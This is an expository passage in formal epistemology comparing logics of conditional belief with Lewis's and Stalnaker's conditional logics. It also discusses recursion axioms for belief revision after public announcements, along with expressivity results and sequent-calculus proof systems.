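We can turn a plausibility order into spheres as in the proof of Grove's theorem. To go back, we count x as at least as plausible as y if every sphere that contains y also contains x. Board and others had suggested that plausibility models and sphere models are equivalent for a single agent. Girlando and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, and also prove directly that the axioms of conditional doxastic logic are sound and complete for sphere models.

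### Two translations

In *Hypersequent calculus for the logic of conditional belief* (2018), Girlando, Lellmann and Olivetti identify the resulting logic as a multi-agent version of VTA. They start from Lewis's comparison of propositions, which they read as comparative plausibility. The formula A ≼ D, "A is at least as plausible as D", is true if every sphere that contains a D-world also contains an A-world. This is the negation of D ≺ A, Lewis's "D is more possible than A". The formula ⊥ ≼ A is true only if no sphere contains an A-world, so it means that A is impossible for the agent.

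Conditional belief and comparative plausibility can each define the other:

- B^A C ⇔ (⊥ ≼ A) ∨ ¬((A ∧ ¬C) ≼ (A ∧ C))
- A ≼ D ⇔ B^(A ∨ D) ⊥ ∨ ¬B^(A ∨ D) ¬A

The first equivalence is Lewis's definition of the counterfactual by comparative possibility, with B^A C in place of the conditional, so any difference between the logics of the two operators must come from the conditions on the spheres. A is at least as plausible as D, by the second equivalence, if the agent does not rule out A on the supposition that at least one of them is true. The extra clause covers the case where both are impossible.

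In terms of comparative plausibility, VTA has these axioms and one rule, in addition to propositional logic:

| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | If D ⊃ A is a theorem, so is A ≼ D. | A proposition is at least as plausible as anything that entails it. |
| CPA | (A ≼ (A ∨ D)) ∨ (D ≼ (A ∨ D)) | A disjunction is no more plausible than its more plausible half. |
| TR | ((A ≼ D) ∧ (D ≼ C)) ⊃ (A ≼ C) | Comparisons are transitive. |
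| CO | (A ≼ D) ∨ (D ≼ A) | Any two propositions are comparable. |
| N | ¬(⊥ ≼ ⊤) | Something is possible for the agent. |
| T | (⊥ ≼ ¬A) ⊃ A | If ¬A is impossible for her, A is true. |
| A1 | (A ≼ D) ⊃ (⊥ ≼ ¬(A ≼ D)) | If a comparison is true, she knows that it is. |
| A2 | ¬(A ≼ D) ⊃ (⊥ ≼ (A ≼ D)) | If a comparison is false, she knows that it is. |

Some axioms of belief become trivial in this notation. Success, B^A A, translates into a formula equivalent to the tautology (⊥ ≼ A) ∨ ¬(⊥ ≼ A). Positive introspection, B^A C ⇒ B^D B^A C, is harder to prove. Let X stand for B^A C, and suppose X is true.

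1. By the first translation, either the comparison ⊥ ≼ A is true or the comparison (A ∧ ¬C) ≼ (A ∧ C) is false. Let P be whichever of these two facts holds. By A1 in the first case and A2 in the second, ¬P is impossible for the agent.
2. P entails X, so ¬X entails ¬P. By CPR and TR, ¬X is impossible for her too, and so is "D and ¬X", which entails ¬X.
3. Now suppose that she does not believe X given D. By the translation, D is possible for her, and "D and ¬X" is at least as plausible as "D and X". Since "D and ¬X" is impossible, TR makes "D and X" impossible as well.
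4. By CPA, one of these two propositions is at least as plausible as D. Both are impossible, so by TR again D is impossible, which contradicts step 3.

She therefore believes X given D, whatever D is. Step 2 establishes something stronger, that she knows X. A similar argument yields negative introspection.

### Were the axioms "very different"?

We can derive Board's two axioms of informational economy from Lewis's V by replacing □→ with conditional belief, although neither axiom looks like anything in V.

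According to the axiom IE(a), if an agent believes C given A, she has the same beliefs given "A and C" as given A. By ID, she also believes A given A, so given A she believes "A and C". Given "A and C", she believes A. She therefore believes each proposition given the other, so by CSO she has the same beliefs given either one.

Under IE(b), if C is compatible with what the agent believes given A, then she believes D given "A and C" exactly when she believes C ⇒ D given A. Suppose first that she believes C ⇒ D given A. Because C is compatible with what she believes given A, CV lets us add C to the condition, so she believes C ⇒ D given "A and C", and therefore D. For the other direction, suppose she believes D given "A and C". Then she also believes C ⇒ D given "A and C". She believes it given "A and not C" too, since C ⇒ D is true whenever C is false. It is a theorem of V that whatever holds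 given each of two propositions holds given their disjunction. The disjunction of "A and C" and "A and not C" is equivalent to A, so she believes C ⇒ D given A.

The correspondence extends to all four of Board's systems. His conditions R1 and R2 describe nested spheres that satisfy the limit assumption, which adds no theorems to V. R3 is absoluteness and R4 is total reflexivity. The completeness proofs for Board's and Lewis's systems then imply that BRS has the same theorems as V, BRSI the same as VA, BRSC the same as VT, and BRSIC the same as VTA, with a copy of the conditional for each agent.

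So Board's remark fairly describes how the axioms look, but as a claim about the logics it is wrong if we compare his systems with Lewis's whole family. It is right only if we compare them with VC and C2, the systems that Lewis and Stalnaker intended for conditionals, because conditional belief lacks the distinctive axioms of those systems.

### The principles that carry over

*Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) lists five properties of selection functions that return sets of worlds: identity, well-ordering, nesting, centring and uniqueness. The first three yield the basic variably strict conditional. Adding centring gives Lewis's counterfactual, and adding uniqueness as well gives Stalnaker's conditional. Conditional belief keeps only the first three properties.

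The table compares the principles one at a time. OR is the theorem about disjunctions that IE(b) required.

| Lewis's or Stalnaker's principle | Read as belief | AGM counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID: A □→ A | Given A, she believes A. | Success | Kept |
| MOD: (¬A □→ A) ⊃ (D □→ A) | What she believes even given its negation, she believes given anything. | Closure, since by Consistency only logical truths qualify | Kept |
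| CSO (a7 in C2) | If A and D each hold given the other, they lead to the same beliefs. | Follows from Conjunction 1 and 2 with Consistency and Congruence | Kept |
| OR: ((A □→ C) ∧ (D □→ C)) ⊃ ((A ∨ D) □→ C) | What she believes given A and given D, she believes given "A or D". | Conjunction 1 | Kept |
| CV | She can add C to the condition A unless she believes ¬C given A. | Conjunction 2 | Kept |
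| Total reflexivity: □A ⊃ A | What she knows is true. | Roughly Consistency | Kept |
| Limit assumption | If A is conceivable, some A-worlds are the most plausible. | Part of what secures Consistency | Kept, but adds no axiom |
| Absoluteness | She is right about her own conditional beliefs. | None, since belief sets contain no beliefs about beliefs | Kept, though VC and C2 lack it |
| Weak centring (a6 in C2): (A □→ C) ⊃ (A ⊃ C) | If A is true, whatever she believes given A is true. | Inclusion takes its place | Dropped |
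| The rest of centring: (A ∧ C) ⊃ (A □→ C) | If A is true, she believes every truth given A. | Preservation takes its place | Dropped |
| Conditional excluded middle (a5 in C2): (A □→ C) ∨ (A □→ ¬C) | Given A, she has an opinion about everything. | None | Dropped |

The logic of conditional belief keeps five of the seven axioms of C2 and drops a5 and a6. Some weaker principles that Stalnaker could derive from these two then have to be added as axioms. They include CV and □A ⊃ A. The latter is a special case of a6, because if ¬A > A is true, then by a6 so is ¬A ⊃ A, which is equivalent to A.

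To see why belief cannot satisfy the three dropped principles, we can use a trivial antecedent for the first two:

- Weak centring would give B^⊤ C ⇒ C, so every belief would be true.
- The rest of centring would give C ⇒ B^⊤ C, so the agent would believe every truth.
- Conditional excluded middle would give B^A C ∨ B^A ¬C for every A and C, so she would be opinionated under every supposition.

The observers of Private Jones violate all three. If the army did send him, both observers have a false belief and lack a true one. The second observer also has no opinion about whether Jones is a coward. Revision would have little use in a theory that excluded such people, since nobody could discover that she had been wrong.

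### Why centring and introspection are incompatible

Absoluteness fails for ordinary counterfactuals because different worlds have different closest worlds. For belief, it amounts to introspection, as in Board's models. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) obtains full introspection for degrees of belief in the same way, because in its models a formula about the agent's belief is true at every world if it is true at one.

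Lewis's counterfactual requires centring, whereas conditional belief requires absoluteness if the agent is introspective. No useful operator can satisfy both conditions, because together they leave only one world in each of Lewis's systems of spheres.

We can also derive the collapse from the axioms of belief, without mentioning spheres. Suppose that A is false.

1. By centring, the agent believes every truth, so she believes ¬A.
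2. By positive introspection, she also believes, given A, that she believes ¬A.
3. By weak centring, "if she believes ¬A, then ¬A" is a theorem, so she believes it given A.
4. She therefore believes ¬A given A. By success she also believes A given A, so given A she believes everything.

If A is false, B^A C is true for every C. If A is true, the two halves of centring make B^A C true exactly when C is true. These are the truth conditions of A ⊃ C, so the conditional becomes the material conditional, which Stalnaker and Lewis set out to replace. Belief, knowledge and truth also become the same thing.

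Retaining only weak centring does not help much, because with absoluteness it still leaves each agent with a single sphere around each world, so she knows everything she believes. This is Aumann's partition model of knowledge, in which players never need to revise a belief.

One operator therefore cannot be both Lewis's counterfactual and the conditional belief of an introspective agent, even though the same clause defines both. We could include both operators in one language, but each would need its own spheres.

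### Beliefs after an announcement

B^A C describes an agent's beliefs before she learns anything. We need formulas about a changed model to describe what she believes afterwards. Van Benthem's *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (2007) supplies these formulas and shows how to calculate her later beliefs from her earlier conditional ones.

Van Benthem distinguishes hard information, which removes worlds, from soft information, which only reorders them. If I see someone play the ace of spades, I know that nobody holds it any more, so I can delete every world where somebody does. If I see an opponent smile, I may think it more likely that she holds a trump card, but I cannot rule out that she doesn't.

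He writes [!P]C for "after a true public announcement that P, C is the case". The announcement deletes all the worlds where P is false. If this removes all of an agent's live worlds, she turns to the most plausible worlds that are left. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) still treats plausibility orders as the standard remedy for such cases.

The recursion axiom for belief is:

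[!P]BC ⇔ (P ⇒ B^P [!P]C)

It is called a recursion axiom because it reduces a formula about beliefs after the announcement to one in which the announcement applies only to the simpler formula C. The most plausible worlds after the announcement are those that were the most plausible P-worlds before it. The condition P appears on the right because only truths can be announced.

If C is a plain fact, the announcement does not affect it, so we can replace [!P]C with C. Suppose Ann hides the marble in her right hand and Bob then sees her go on. He then believes it is in her left hand, because he already believed this given that she went on. Van Benthem describes conditional beliefs as "pre-encoding" later ones.

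We cannot make this replacement if C concerns beliefs. Let M be "Ann goes on, and Bob does not believe that she does". In Left and Right, M is true before the game. By success, Bob believes M given M. But if somebody announces M, he comes to believe that Ann goes on, which makes M false, and he knows that M is now false. So B^M M is true, while [!M]BM is false wherever M is true. The axiom gives the right answer because [!M]M is also false there.

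For this reason, van Benthem and Smets consider success the most controversial AGM postulate once agents can learn about beliefs. The original AGM theory avoids the difficulty by excluding beliefs about beliefs from belief sets.

A second axiom covers conditional beliefs after an announcement. For plain facts C and D, it reduces to:

[!P]B^D C ⇔ (P ⇒ B^(P ∧ D) C)

This gives us the formulas for repeated learning that Board's language lacked. To find out what an agent believes after learning first P and then D, we apply the axioms twice and arrive at her original beliefs given "P and D". Van Benthem proves that a complete logic of conditional belief becomes a complete logic of announcements when we add these axioms and similar ones for negation, conjunction and basic facts. Every formula with announcements is equivalent to one without them, so if the original logic is decidable, the extended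 one is too.

Soft information requires different axioms. Van Benthem gives them for two ways of reordering worlds, which are Spohn's bold and cautious rules under other names. The bold rule puts all the P-worlds ahead of the others. For plain facts, the agent then believes C given D in two cases:

1. "P and D" is conceivable, and she believed C given "P and D".
2. "P and D" is inconceivable, and she believed C given D.

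Van Benthem's formula omits the first half of case 2, and the omission matters, although a note describes it as harmless. Suppose the observer of Private Jones believes that the army did not send him, and then applies the bold rule to the news that it did. Without the omitted half, case 2 would imply that she still believes the army did not send him, although every world where it did now comes first. Van Benthem's explanation of the axiom distinguishes the two cases correctly, so the error is in the formula and is easy to fix.

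### Expressive power and proof systems

Formulas about conditional belief do not determine an agent's whole plausibility order. *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (Andersen, Bolander and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two agents, a and b. Agent a cannot distinguish three worlds and ranks them first, second and third in plausibility. A fact p is true in all three, but b knows p only in the second. The first and third worlds satisfy the same formulas, so we can move the third anywhere in a's order without changing which formulas are true. But if we moved the second to the top, a would believe that b knows p.

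More generally, among worlds that satisfy the same formulas, only the position of the most plausible one matters. Andersen and colleagues also prove that a language with safe belief is more expressive than a language with conditional belief. Languages with conditional belief and languages with numbered degrees of belief can each express some things that the other cannot.

Axioms are useful for comparing logics, but it is hard to find proofs with them because they don't show where to start. Logicians therefore look for sequent calculi, in which one works backwards from a formula, breaking it into simpler parts until each branch ends in something obviously valid or gets stuck. Girlando and colleagues devised the first such calculus for conditional doxastic logic. Its rules use labels for worlds and spheres, and a failed search yields a finite model in which the formula is false. The calculus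 therefore provides a procedure for deciding whether a given formula is a theorem.

Girlando, Lellmann and Olivetti found a calculus without labels for a single agent, in which every line of a proof corresponds to a formula of the logic. It stores all the comparisons of plausibility in one place, which is possible because each comparison has the same truth value in every world. They left open the case of several agents, where a comparison's truth value can differ between worlds.

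In *GL-based calculi for PCL and its deontic cousin*, Ciabattoni, Rozplokhas and Tesi (2025) study a closely related logic that allows incomparable worlds. The logic combines Burgess's general logic of conditionals with the two introspection axioms and weak consistency, so it is single-agent conditional doxastic logic without CV. They present it as a logic of obligation, but it also suits a believer who cannot rank every pair of worlds.

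Ciabattoni and colleagues use an operator Bet, where Bet A means that A is true in every better world. For belief, we can read "better" as "more plausible". A world is among the best A-worlds if A and Bet ¬A are both true there. The conditional from A to C requires C to be true in every accessible world where "A and Bet ¬A" is true. Bet obeys the rules of GL, a logic developed to describe what can be proved in arithmetic, so they can adapt an existing calculus. For Burgess's logic, proof search needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, which is the best possible.

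For example, they apply the procedure to CV, which is not a theorem of Burgess's logic. The search fails and produces a counterexample with three accessible worlds where the antecedent is true. These match three of the four worlds in Lin's version of the example about Verdi, Bizet and Satie. The counterexample works without the fourth, where Verdi and Bizet are French and Satie is Italian.
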